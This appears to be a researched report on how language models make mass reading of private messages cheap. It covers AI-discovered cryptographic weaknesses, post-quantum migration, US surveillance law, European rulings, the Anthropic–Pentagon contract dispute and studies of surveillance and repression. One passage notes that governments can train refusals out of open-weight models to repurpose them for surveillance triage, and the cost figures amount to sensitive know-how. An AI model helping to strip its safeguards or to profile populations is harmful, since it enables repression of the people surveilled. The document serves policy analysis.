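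Anyone can rewrite the search for a cipher's key as a 3-SAT puzzle, so a fast enough solver would break every cipher in use. The new algorithm isn't known to be anywhere near fast enough. The result applies as puzzles grow without limit, while a cipher has a fixed size, and rewriting it as a puzzle adds a huge number of variables. If the puzzle for AES-128 had 10,000 variables, a solver that took 2 to the power of *n*/log₂*n* steps for *n* variables would contradict the hypothesis but still need about 2⁷⁵⁰ steps, compared with 2¹²⁸ for trying every key.

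The history of RSA is somewhat reassuring. For decades, mathematicians have had methods of factoring that take less than exponential time, and engineers have responded by using longer keys.

The refutation removes one reason for confidence, because many arguments that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis. According to a similar rumour in November, AI would soon settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A proof that the answer is yes would threaten encryption if it came with a practical algorithm, but the answer is usually expected to be no, and proving that would not break encryption.

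On November 28, Cook made the related argument that proving something mathematicians already believe doesn't break a cipher, because an attack needs a new idea. Cook therefore thought it less likely that AI companies were hiding a break in public-key encryption. But the refutation of the hypothesis had overturned a common belief, so AI had already produced new ideas of roughly the kind an attack needs. A week later, the companies disclosed that they had withheld something.

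### The undisclosed weaknesses

On December 2 the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The same day, the NSA urged the operators of classified and military systems to move to post-quantum cryptography at once. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

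Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected standards or said whether the discoveries weaken them or break them completely. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) offers the best-argued guess in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. The NSA told operators to look for older algorithms to replace, including the common 256-bit elliptic curves but not larger curves or RSA, which the agency accepts as stopgaps. Valsorda concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack works on ordinary computers.

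A more innocent possibility is that the NSA was just repeating its existing rules. The guidance never describes the listed algorithms as broken, and the government had not approved any of them for its national security systems, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). But Soghoian notes that Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, was broken. Cryptographers often call a scheme broken when an attack takes less computation than expected, even if nobody could run it in practice.

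The question matters for private messages because Signal and WhatsApp have long used 256-bit curves by default, as Wang (2026) observes in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* Wang suspects that the NSA had known of the weakness since 2015 or earlier. If so, the agency and its allies might be able to decrypt selected traffic that they had recorded. This is speculation, and Soghoian, who is also suspicious of the agency, writes that only people with access to classified information can say.

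Even if Valsorda is right, whether a state could read everyone's messages would depend on the cost of breaking each key. Valsorda thinks the official wording could describe a barely practical attack that few organisations can afford. Modern messaging apps replace their keys often, so an attacker would have to break many keys to read one conversation. At $1,000 a key, the weakness would work much like the access designs that make every decryption expensive. It would expose a few thousand chosen people but not everyone else, until someone improved the attack.

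### What post-quantum encryption changes

Post-quantum cryptography replaces older public-key methods with ones, such as ML-KEM, that no known quantum algorithm can break in practice. Quantum computers large enough to threaten the older methods don't exist yet. The upgrade has become more urgent because the new standards also avoid the weaknesses that the AI companies found.

Many systems use a hybrid of old and new:

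1. The two devices agree on one secret with an older method, usually an elliptic curve.
2. They agree on a second secret with ML-KEM.
3. They combine the two secrets into the key that encrypts the data.

An attacker has to break both the 256-bit curve and ML-KEM to get the key, so the data stays protected if only one of them fails. A hybrid can't help if both fail, which is why the review panel recommended combining schemes built on different mathematics and using the highest security level available. Martin reports that ML-KEM, usually alongside an older algorithm, protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company. Signal began adding post-quantum protection in 2023, and Apple's iMessage followed in 2024.

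Governments and companies have different timetables for the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish upgrading their systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than previously planned. According to Matishak and Martin, a US executive order from June gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish but requires the most important systems to adopt the new key exchange by 2030. Otto, however, describes 2030 as the deadline for the whole federal transition.

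Soghoian warns that a rushed upgrade could cost more and take important systems down, and the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises most users to take "a measured approach". The NSA wants organisations to build systems that can swap algorithms quickly (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). This is sensible if AI keeps finding weaknesses, because nobody knows which algorithm will need replacing next.

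### Traffic recorded now and read later

Upgrading encryption protects only messages sent afterward. A state can record encrypted traffic today, including the exchange in which two phones agree on a key, and wait until it can break that exchange. American agencies warned about this in NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023), and the NSA said in December 2026 that adversaries are already doing it.

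Storage is not an obstacle. Even if encryption and routing data made the example country's messages ten times larger than plain text, disks to hold a year of them would cost only about $11,000.

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a test for whether an organisation has left an encryption upgrade too late. Let *x* be the number of years a message must stay secret, *y* the years until the upgrade is finished, and *z* the years until someone can break the old encryption, which AI shortens by an unknown amount. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some messages will become readable while they still need to be secret. Suppose an activist's messages could endanger people for 20 years, the app finishes its upgrade in three, and a practical attack arrives in ten. Everything the activist sends in the next three years will then be readable for at least a decade while it is still dangerous.

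Language models also make the archive more valuable. In the past, a government that broke ten-year-old encryption would have had far more messages than people to read them, as the Stasi did with letters. The example country's messages over ten years come to 7.3 trillion, and reading them once would take 187,500 people another decade. At today's prices, the small language model could read them all for about $11 million. The government could then ask who had sheltered a particular journalist years earlier, or which judges had mocked the president in private.

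The government would still have to pay to open the messages. If decryption cost one cent per message, opening the ten-year archive would cost $73 billion, over 6,000 times the cost of reading it. A mathematical break in the encryption therefore threatens everyone only when it becomes cheap to repeat. Even at one cent per message, though, the government could open everything one person sent in those ten years for $1,460.

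## Checking what law and company contracts forbid

American law lets intelligence agencies use software to sort and label the messages they hold, and the court that oversees the agencies doesn't treat this as a search until someone retrieves or uses the results. European human rights law treats every stage of bulk interception as an interference with privacy, but permits it with safeguards. AI companies' contracts add further limits, which the parties can renegotiate in private. Nearly all of these rules govern what officials may do with messages the state can already read.

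### Whether a machine can search a message

In December 2005, the New York Times revealed that the NSA had been monitoring some Americans' international communications without warrants. Days later, Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, defended such programmes in a Washington Post article, *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*. He argued that collecting and processing data by machine cannot in itself invade privacy, because a computer is not a sentient being. He added that the computer's sifting protects privacy, because it keeps most messages from reaching an intelligence officer.

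In the example country, models read the messages of all 50 million people, and officers see 5,000 cases a day. On Posner's view, at most 5,000 people, or 0.01% of the population, lose any privacy on a given day, whereas everyone does if machine reading counts as a loss of privacy.

One reply is that a machine can harm someone without any person reading the message. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret to oversee much of this work, has given the example of an algorithm that adds someone to a no-fly list. Schneier made a different reply in his 2014 essay *Surveillance by Algorithm*, arguing that people don't mind undressing in front of a dog because it won't remember the details or tell anyone, but a computer may do both.

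Language models strengthen both replies. The software of 2005 mostly matched names, numbers and words, so an officer had to read a message to learn what it meant. With a language model, an officer can learn what 10,000 people think of the government without reading any of their messages. Posner's argument still works for software that checks a message and immediately discards it, but not for software that stores its conclusions about everyone.

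American legal scholars mostly agree with Posner on the narrow point, according to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review. They think the harm comes from what people later see or do. The law professor Orin Kerr, for example, argues that a search occurs when private information becomes visible to a human, but he leaves AI-based searches out of his analysis because their workings are opaque.

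### How Section 702 works

The question matters most in practice under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Congress passed it in 2008 to let agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a court order for each person. Analysts pick the targets, and the surveillance court reviews only the general procedures, normally once a year. The program had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the privacy site anoni.net.

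Three sets of rules are meant to protect Americans:

1. Targeting rules decide whose communications an agency may collect. The target must be a foreigner whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad, and must be a likely source of foreign intelligence.
2. Minimisation rules limit what agencies keep and share about Americans whose messages they collect incidentally, usually because those Americans were talking to a target. Agencies must delete irrelevant material and generally replace names with labels.
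3. Querying rules control searches of the stored messages. An analyst needs a foreign intelligence purpose, search terms that are not too broad, and a written justification based on facts.

The NSA has refused to estimate how many Americans' messages it holds. If each target had written to just three Americans, with no overlap between targets, the database would contain messages from over a million Americans.

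Encryption limits the database before any of these rules apply, because companies can't hand over the content of chats they can't decrypt.

### Whether a query is a new search

The surveillance court called the FBI's violations of the querying rules "persistent and widespread". They included searches for people arrested at protests and for political donors. The FBI has since cut its searches for Americans' data from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024. The number rose 34% to 7,413 in 2025, which the Director of National Intelligence's office described as a slight increase. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, warned that the true number may be much higher because the FBI doesn't track all its searches.

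Judges disagree about whether such a search needs a warrant. The main case concerns Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent US resident whom the FBI arrested in 2011 on the way to Pakistan and who pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorists. Prosecutors revealed only after his sentencing that some of the evidence derived from Section 702. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026), an appeals court held that the government could collect his messages to foreign targets without a warrant. But it also held that searching them later was a separate event under the Fourth Amendment and had to be reasonable in itself. The court compared the case to a phone that police lawfully seize but need a warrant to search.

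In early 2025 a district judge went further and ruled that the FBI should have obtained a warrant. The searches took place over many months, so the FBI had time to ask for one. Prosecutors could still use the evidence because the agents had followed the rules as understood in 2011. The appeals court heard the case again in April 2026, according to ACLU (2026).

The surveillance court took the opposite view in 2024. It judged the programme as a whole and found that the three sets of rules together made these searches reasonable. The Texas note argues that this approach is better because a collection built around foreign targets reveals less about an American than a phone does. That is probably true of most Americans in the database, but not of someone whose family or colleagues live abroad.

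### What the surveillance court has let machines do

In 2023 the NSA rewrote its rules to separate "processing" from querying. Processing covers any action by a machine to "identify, curate, label, or organize" intercepted material, until the machine shows the material to a person or uses it in an investigation. The court approved the change, reasoning that information inside the system harms nobody until someone inspects it or acts on it, and that processing might improve privacy.

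A year later the court approved a CIA tool that automatically mines new material as it arrives. An analyst sees the results only after choosing to use the tool and submitting a proper query. The technical details are secret, but the Texas note suggests it resembles a search engine with a semantic index.

The note derives a test of human observability from these decisions. Under this test, a system's use of private information needs closer legal scrutiny only when it makes that information observable outside the system. Building an index would not meet the test, but showing an analyst a message would. Putting someone on a no-fly list would also meet it, even if no official ever saw why, so the test answers the objection that machines can act alone.

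One weakness is that a model could read every message in the database and label some of the senders "probable strike organiser", and this would seem to count as processing as long as nobody looked at the labels or acted on them. The legal check would come only when an analyst asked for the list. By then the model would have done nearly all the work, and the state would have a file on everyone, with only a rule to stop officials from opening it.

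The note also concludes that AI cannot run queries by itself, because each one needs a factual justification written beforehand. This may not hold for long, since a model can easily write a plausible justification and a busy analyst may approve whatever it suggests.

The court's latest ruling may have changed what the law allows. CyberScoop reported that an opinion of March 17, 2026, stopped the government from using certain tools to analyse communications, and that the Justice Department was appealing. Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of the programme, said the court had found "major compliance problems". In September, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the administration had missed a legal deadline for declassifying a surveillance court opinion, apparently this one. The ruling was still unpublished in early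 December, so outsiders cannot tell which tools the court objected to or whether they used language models.

### How models weaken the rules on Americans' data

In a July 2026 article for Just Security, Faiza Patel argues that the minimisation and querying rules assume human readers and work much less well once a model does the reading. Patel is a lawyer at the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for surveillance reform.

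#### Retention

Agencies must normally delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years. They can keep it longer if a senior official confirms in writing that it has foreign intelligence value. At the small model's price, a model could write a million such justifications of 100 tokens each for about $50. An official who spent ten seconds on each would need about 350 eight-hour days to check them, so the signature would soon become a formality. Analysts may also mark more material as valuable because a future model might find something in it.

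#### Masking

Intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1". An analyst who wants the name must ask for it, and the agency records the request. But a model given several reports may identify the person from the details, much as Lermen and colleagues' system identified forum users. Nobody would have requested the name, and there might be no record that the model had supplied it.

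#### Querying

The extra rules for searches about Americans apply when someone enters an American's name, email address or other identifier. In Patel's example, an analyst asks a model who is organising a protest. The model can find a person whose messages never contain the word "protest", without the analyst typing anyone's name. Patel concludes that a model can get round the limits on specific Americans' information by accessing all Americans' information.

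The analyst would still need a foreign intelligence purpose, and an ordinary domestic protest doesn't provide one. But an official could claim that a foreign government was behind the protest, and the FBI has run improper searches despite the purpose rule.

A law that requires a warrant for search terms linked to an American would not cover this search, but a law that requires one before an official sees an American's messages, however the system found them, probably would. Agencies could also log every American whose messages a model retrieves or describes, not just the words the analyst typed.

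Patel argues from how the rules are written and what models can do, not from documented abuses. The agencies have not disclosed how they apply the rules to language models. Patel wants Congress to make the agencies show that the limits still work and report how the models perform, since the models' mistakes could also put innocent people under investigation.

### Collection under Executive Order 12333

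Section 702 covers collection inside the United States. Most collection abroad falls under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981. The order allows bulk interception without court supervision. Under one programme, SOMALGET, the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. If the country's roughly 400,000 people used their phones as much as the people in the cost estimate, transcribing all their calls would now cost about $3,300 a day.

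Patel thinks the order almost certainly brings in far more material than Section 702. The order's privacy rules are broadly similar but weaker. For instance, the FBI has no specific rules for searching this material for information about Americans and needs only a "valid purpose". The executive branch writes the rules and checks its own compliance, so a new administration can loosen them without asking Congress or a judge.

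Foreigners have even less protection. Reform bills would require warrants only for Americans' data. A 2022 executive order extended some safeguards to people from approved countries, but for everyone else abroad, encryption may be the only obstacle to American machine reading that the US government can't remove by changing its own rules.

### The lapse of Section 702

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but the surveillance continued. The surveillance court had approved a new one-year certification in March, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain valid until they run out. Sledge (2026) gives that date as March 17, 2027, in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Companies must still comply until then. The Brennan Center points out that when Yahoo refused to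 comply during a similar gap in 2008, the court ordered it to.

Congress had tried to renew the law in the spring. The House passed a three-year extension by 235 votes to 191. The bill toughened criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to justify in writing its searches for Americans' information (ABC News (2026)). The Senate rejected a three-year renewal, and Congress agreed only on short extensions. Democratic support then collapsed when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official and political ally, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily.

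| Proposal | Main change | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8035 | Renews Section 702 unchanged | Introduced |
| S. 3893 | Requires a warrant for Americans' data and narrows the range of companies that must help | Introduced |
| S. 4082 and H.R. 7901 | Require a warrant for Americans' data | Introduced |
| Renewal through the annual defence bill | Terms not settled | Under discussion as of mid-November |

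Supporters of renewing Section 702 hope to act before the new Congress, with its Democratic majorities, takes office. Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that waiting would lead to "a very different 702". Opponents expect the same and want to wait for that reason. *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (Demand Progress, 2026) describes a letter in which Demand Progress and 26 other groups asked leaders to keep the renewal out of the defence bill.

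If Congress does nothing, agencies will generally need a court order for each target whose communications they collect inside the United States. Two senior Republican senators have already urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

### The case for the programme

Defenders of Section 702 argue that it works. The government says that information from the programme accounts for more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief, the president's main intelligence summary, and that the programme helped stop an attack on a Taylor Swift concert in 2024. Defenders also argue that individual court orders could not replace the programme at its present size. A judge who spent ten minutes on each of the 349,823 targets would need about 29 years, and many targets would not qualify, because an order requires probable cause that the person is a foreign power or its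 agent.

Defenders also deny that the programme spies on Americans. Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee say that it collects an American's information only when a foreign target talks to or about that person, and that Congress made more than 50 reforms in 2024. The fall in FBI searches suggests that some of the reforms had an effect.

Opponents of a warrant requirement argue that officials often search for an American's name at the start of an inquiry, before they have enough evidence to get a warrant, and that the American may even be the victim of a foreign plot. CSIS's *Section 702* adds that the government doesn't need a warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI can get a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority in a tax fraud case.

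The tax comparison is weaker than it looks, because American law generally requires a judge's order before the tax authority releases a return for an investigation of a non-tax crime, even though the government already holds the return lawfully. The figure for the president's brief doesn't settle the argument about warrants either, because it measures the value of the whole programme, and a warrant rule for Americans' data would still allow the collection on foreigners. The point about early inquiries is the strongest, but a warrant law could partly address it with exceptions for emergencies and for victims who consent.

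### Two rulings from Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights does not accept Posner's position. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), it considered British bulk interception that Edward Snowden had revealed, and divided the process into four stages:

1. The agency intercepts communications and stores them for a time.
2. Software applies selectors, such as an email address, to the stored material.
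3. Analysts examine what the software has selected.
4. The agency keeps the results, uses them and may share them.

The court held that the right to privacy applies at every stage, and that the interference grows as the process continues. Collecting messages and immediately discarding them is a minor interference, while the strongest safeguards are needed when an analyst examines someone's messages. Storing data is also an interference, even if only a computer can interpret it.

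A language model that screens messages combines two of these stages. It runs before any analyst is involved, like a selector, but it also interprets and evaluates what people wrote, like an analyst. If courts consider only whether a human or a machine does the reading, a state could have machines read everyone's messages under the lighter safeguards. Courts should require the stronger safeguards if they focus instead on what information the system extracts. That approach fits the court's reasoning better, because the court tied the need for safeguards to the seriousness of the intrusion.

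The court allowed bulk interception provided that an independent body approves it at the outset, its necessity and proportionality are checked at each stage, and it is independently reviewed afterwards. The old British system failed partly because a minister approved the warrants instead of an independent body. Britain had already changed that rule by the time of the judgment.

*Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) dealt with encryption directly. Russia's security service had ordered the messaging company Telegram to help it decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects. Telegram replied that it could not do so for their end-to-end encrypted chats without weakening encryption for everyone. The court sided with a Telegram user who had challenged the order, finding that a duty to decrypt such messages was disproportionate if it weakened protection for all users. It also noted that a backdoor would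 make general and indiscriminate surveillance technically possible.

This reasoning matches the test of whether a mechanism could be used on everyone, and it counts heavily against key escrow and compulsory scanning. A method that works on one seized phone at a time may have a better chance of being lawful, though the manufacturer would still have to build it into every phone. The ruling is also relevant to the British order to Apple, since Britain remains bound by the Convention. The British government could argue that withholding an optional feature for backups is different from breaking the encryption of a messaging app.

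Russia had left the Convention system in 2022, and the judgment had no practical effect there because the court depends on governments to comply with its rulings.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

An AI company can refuse to let a government use its models for surveillance that the law allows. Anthropic tried this in 2026. The year before, it had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its model Claude was soon in use on classified networks. The Pentagon then demanded that its suppliers permit any lawful use. Anthropic wanted to keep two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which they called illegal, but would not let a company decide how the military used its tools.

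On February 26, Amodei publicly refused to give way. In a statement that Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution* quotes at length, he called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" and argued that some of it is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. For example, he said, the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

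The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk, a measure normally aimed at foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under a procurement law while it considered that case. The cases concern whether the government may punish a supplier for its terms, and they don't oblige the Pentagon to accept those terms or buy from Anthropic.

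#### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the sanctions and revised it days later after public criticism. Under the contract, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and this ban also covers the use of purchased data. The contract also prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use the service without a change to the contract.

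On purchased data, this is close to what Anthropic had asked for, but the wording leaves room for dispute. *Claude and the Constitution* asks what monitoring would count as constrained, and what unintentional surveillance the clause would allow. The contract also ties its limits to existing law, including Executive Order 12333. Patel notes that the government doesn't regard its foreign intelligence programmes as domestic surveillance, even when they collect Americans' messages. On that interpretation, the clause would not prevent a model from reading those messages.

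#### Whether Anthropic would have allowed foreign intelligence work

The New York Times reported on March 1 that Anthropic had been willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and had objected mainly to its use on commercial data about Americans. Amodei's statement partly supports this, since it endorses AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions", but it doesn't mention the act or any specific offer. Those details depend on the newspaper's account of private talks.

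If the account is right, even the stricter company would have accepted machine reading of the Section 702 database, which includes Americans' emails and calls. Its refusal would have protected Americans from profiles built from purchased records, but it would have done little to protect the content of messages the NSA had already intercepted, and nothing to protect foreigners.

A company's refusal also has limited effect when other models are available. The Pentagon replaced one supplier with another almost immediately, and a state can run a model with downloadable weights without agreeing to any ongoing supervision. Sorting messages doesn't require the best model, so a handful of leading companies could not prevent it even if they all refused.

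### How easily each protection can be undone

| Protection | Who can undo it | Would the public find out? | What happens to messages sent earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature; judges and officials can also reinterpret it | Yes for a vote, but a new interpretation may be secret | Officials can read whatever the state has stored |
| Executive policy | The president, a minister or an agency head | Not necessarily | The same |
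| Contract with an AI company | The two parties; the government can also change supplier | Only if someone discloses it | The same |
| End-to-end encryption | The app's maker, by choice or under a government order | Usually, if the app changes; the order itself may be secret | Mostly still unreadable, apart from copies on phones and in backups |

Executive policy is the weakest of the four. The Biden administration's framework for AI in national security set limits on surveillance, and the next administration rescinded it without a vote in Congress. A statute is harder to change because legislators must vote in public. But a secret court opinion can also change what a statute means in practice, as happened when the surveillance court approved "processing".

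Encryption can disappear quickly too. Meta chose to remove it from Instagram, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup protection in Britain after a secret order. An assessor should therefore ask what law protects the encryption itself, for example whether ministers can order a company to remove it without a judge's approval.

A legal ban on analysis and end-to-end encryption differ mainly in what happens to old messages when a new government removes the protection. Suppose the example country stores everyone's readable messages for five years under a law that forbids analysing them, and a new government repeals the law. The government immediately has 3.65 trillion messages, which it could analyse with the small model for about $5.5 million. If people had used end-to-end encryption during those years and the new government banned it, officials could read what people wrote after the ban. To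 read the earlier messages, they would have to get into phones or backups, or break the encryption on recorded traffic.

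## Judging whether encryption limits the concentration of power

End-to-end encryption can make it harder for a leader to seize or keep power, but it probably can't prevent either. It mainly forces a government that wants to read everyone's messages to first do something people may notice, such as banning an app or hacking thousands of phones. How much this matters is uncertain, because the main studies of surveillance and repression cover informers, cameras and web use, not private messages.

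### The argument step by step

1. A ruler who wants to watch a whole population needs many people to do the watching.
2. Those people can refuse, leak or change sides.
3. Machine readers do none of this unless someone builds them to.
4. Keeping messages unreadable therefore restores a limit that the need for staff used to provide.

The first premise was true of East Germany and may still be true of China. In an interview with Cheung (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that the Chinese state relies less on facial recognition and GPS tracking for its control than on human watchers.

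Intelligence staff have sometimes refused to carry out surveillance. In 2014, 43 reservists from Israel's Unit 8200 publicly refused to take part in spying on Palestinians. In December 2024, when South Korea's president declared martial law, the head of military counterintelligence asked for help locating about a dozen politicians and other public figures. Hong Jang-won, a deputy director of the national intelligence service, testified that he received such a request and did not act on it. An automated tracking system would have returned the locations. Refusals don't always work, though, and Unit 8200 went on to record far more calls than before.

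Fewer staff also means fewer people who could leak. If each person who works on a secret programme had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it in a given year, the 284,000 officers that the example country would have at the Stasi's ratio would produce about 28 leaks a year. A machine-reading system with 700 officers and 200 engineers would have about a 9% chance of at least one leak a year. But each of those 900 people might know much more than a Stasi officer did. Edward Snowden, a single contractor, exposed programmes that covered much of the world.

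Companies can weaken the third premise by training their models to refuse. This is harder for triage than for most tasks, because a single message with an instruction to sort it by topic shows little sign of mass surveillance. A government can also download an open-weight model and train the refusals out of it.

The fourth premise is only partly right. A shortage of staff limited every kind of surveillance, while encryption limits only the reading of content. Human readers could also be selective. A reader with a conscience might report a planned murder and ignore a joke about the president, but encryption hides both.

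### How reading messages gives a ruler power

#### Finding organisers early

Rulers who fear protests can arrest the organisers or keep everyone else content, for example with better public services. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) argues that dictators rely on keeping people content when they can't tell committed opponents from people who are merely dissatisfied, because people hide opinions that the government punishes. Surveillance reveals who the committed opponents are, which makes arresting them the cheaper method.

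Suppose the example country has 5,000 organisers and a million people who would join a protest if one began. Keeping the million content through public services costs $200 each, or $200 million. Arresting the organisers costs $10,000 each, or $50 million, if the police know who they are. If only one in ten of those arrested is an organiser, the police must arrest 50,000 people at a cost of $500 million, and public services are cheaper. The two methods cost the same when a quarter of those arrested are organisers. Better surveillance can therefore harm people who would never have protested, because the government no longer needs to win them over.

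#### Watching officials and rivals

Dictators are more likely to be overthrown by insiders than by popular uprisings. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Milan Svolik (2012) counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32.

A ruler can have the messages of a small elite read without AI. If 2,000 senior officials each send 40 messages a day, eight people could read them all. But those eight would learn the officials' secrets and might be friends with some of them. Using machines removes that risk and makes it easy to include the next few ranks. Reading the messages of 200,000 army officers, judges and civil servants would take 750 people, or cost $12 a day with the small language model.

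Encryption protects a group of 200,000 people better than a group of a few hundred, because hacking that many phones would cost an agency more and be harder to hide.

#### Deterring speech

People who believe that the state reads their messages may avoid criticising it, even if nobody is reading. Encryption reduces this self-censorship only if people trust it, so a government could still deter some criticism by spreading rumours that it has broken a popular app.

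Surveillance may not keep people compliant for long. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring makes people in China more compliant at first, but that they get used to it and revise their view of the risks. A government could renew the fear by punishing a few people for things they wrote in private.

### What studies of surveillance have found

#### Informers in East Germany

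Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, studied the lasting effects of the Stasi's informers. Areas with more informers might have differed in other ways, so they compared counties on either side of district borders. The Stasi's district offices ran their own surveillance and recruited at different rates, while the central government decided almost everything else. To isolate the effect of a district's policy, they also predicted the number of informers in each county from the average in the rest of its district.

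An increase of one standard deviation in the density of informers was more than a third of the average density. After reunification, people in places with that many more informers trusted strangers 0.1 of a standard deviation less. They earned €84 less a month and spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. They were also less interested in politics and less likely to say they would vote.

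Those findings may not apply to machine surveillance, because the informers were people's friends, neighbours and colleagues. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) reports a survey experiment comparing the two kinds of surveillance, with over 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both kinds discouraged political participation, but digital surveillance did less damage to people's trust in each other and to the regime's legitimacy. If this holds outside universities, machine reading would suit a dictator better than informers, because it deters people without turning them against the government as much.

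#### Databases and cameras in China

Xu's article on repression measured the effects of China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system, by using its staggered introduction. The first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations, and in some places added keyword searches of websites and social media. If someone on a blacklist bought a train ticket to Beijing to complain to the central government, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey.

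Xu compared changes in spending on police, prosecutors and courts between about 40 prefectures that finished this phase by 2005 and some 280 that finished later. Xu estimated the increase at 11.6% with one method and 3.6% with another, and treats these as upper and lower bounds. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly where the system was complete. The total shortfall in welfare, education and agriculture was about 60% larger than the extra security spending, so that spending alone doesn't explain it.

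The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. Each of these counties took about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties did. Xu describes this as almost a doubling, since the average was 0.13 per county. The result held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang. In absolute terms the effect is small. At the same rate, a country of 50 million, equivalent to about 100 counties of average Chinese size, would have about ten more recorded political prisoners a year. The real number is probably higher, because the data include only the cases that human rights groups heard about.

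The two groups of counties had similar numbers of prisoners again by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that people may have learned to avoid surveillance, but could not test either explanation.

#### Facial recognition and unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with police purchases of facial recognition. Police bought more of it just after unrest. This makes the effect of facial recognition hard to measure, because the places with the most AI also have the most protests.

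The researchers avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people gather outdoors but is unrelated to what the police have bought. Weather that usually leads to protests led to fewer of them in places where the police already had more facial recognition. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, which suggests that the result isn't due to some cities being richer or more modern.

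Police forces that bought more of this technology also hired fewer people afterwards, and more of the new staff had skilled desk jobs. This is the best evidence here that machines can replace human watchers. But Beraja and colleagues don't conclude that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance*, an analysis of about 76,000 procurement notices up to May 2020, found that the country's surveillance systems were only partly coordinated and of uncertain effectiveness.

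#### Wikipedia after the Snowden leaks

Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and al-Qaeda, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had been rising until the first Snowden stories appeared in June 2013. They then fell by about 20% to 30%, depending on the method.

Page-view counts don't show who stopped reading or why, and public interest in terrorism may have changed for other reasons. Penney partly addressed this by checking articles on less sensitive subjects, where views did not fall in the same way. The study is still useful because it found a change in a democracy, among people who mostly had nothing to fear from the police.

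#### How close the evidence comes to private messages

| Study | What the state watched | Did it isolate private messages? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichter and colleagues | People's private and working lives, through informers | No | Less trust, lower income and less interest in politics |
| Xu, first phase | Identity checks, travel and some public posts | No | 3.6% to 11.6% more security spending |
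| Xu, second phase | Streets, through cameras | No | Almost twice as many political prisoners |
| Beraja and colleagues | Faces in public places | No | Less unrest in weather that usually leads to protests |
| Penney | Web use, as readers understood it from the news | No | 20% to 30% fewer views of sensitive articles |

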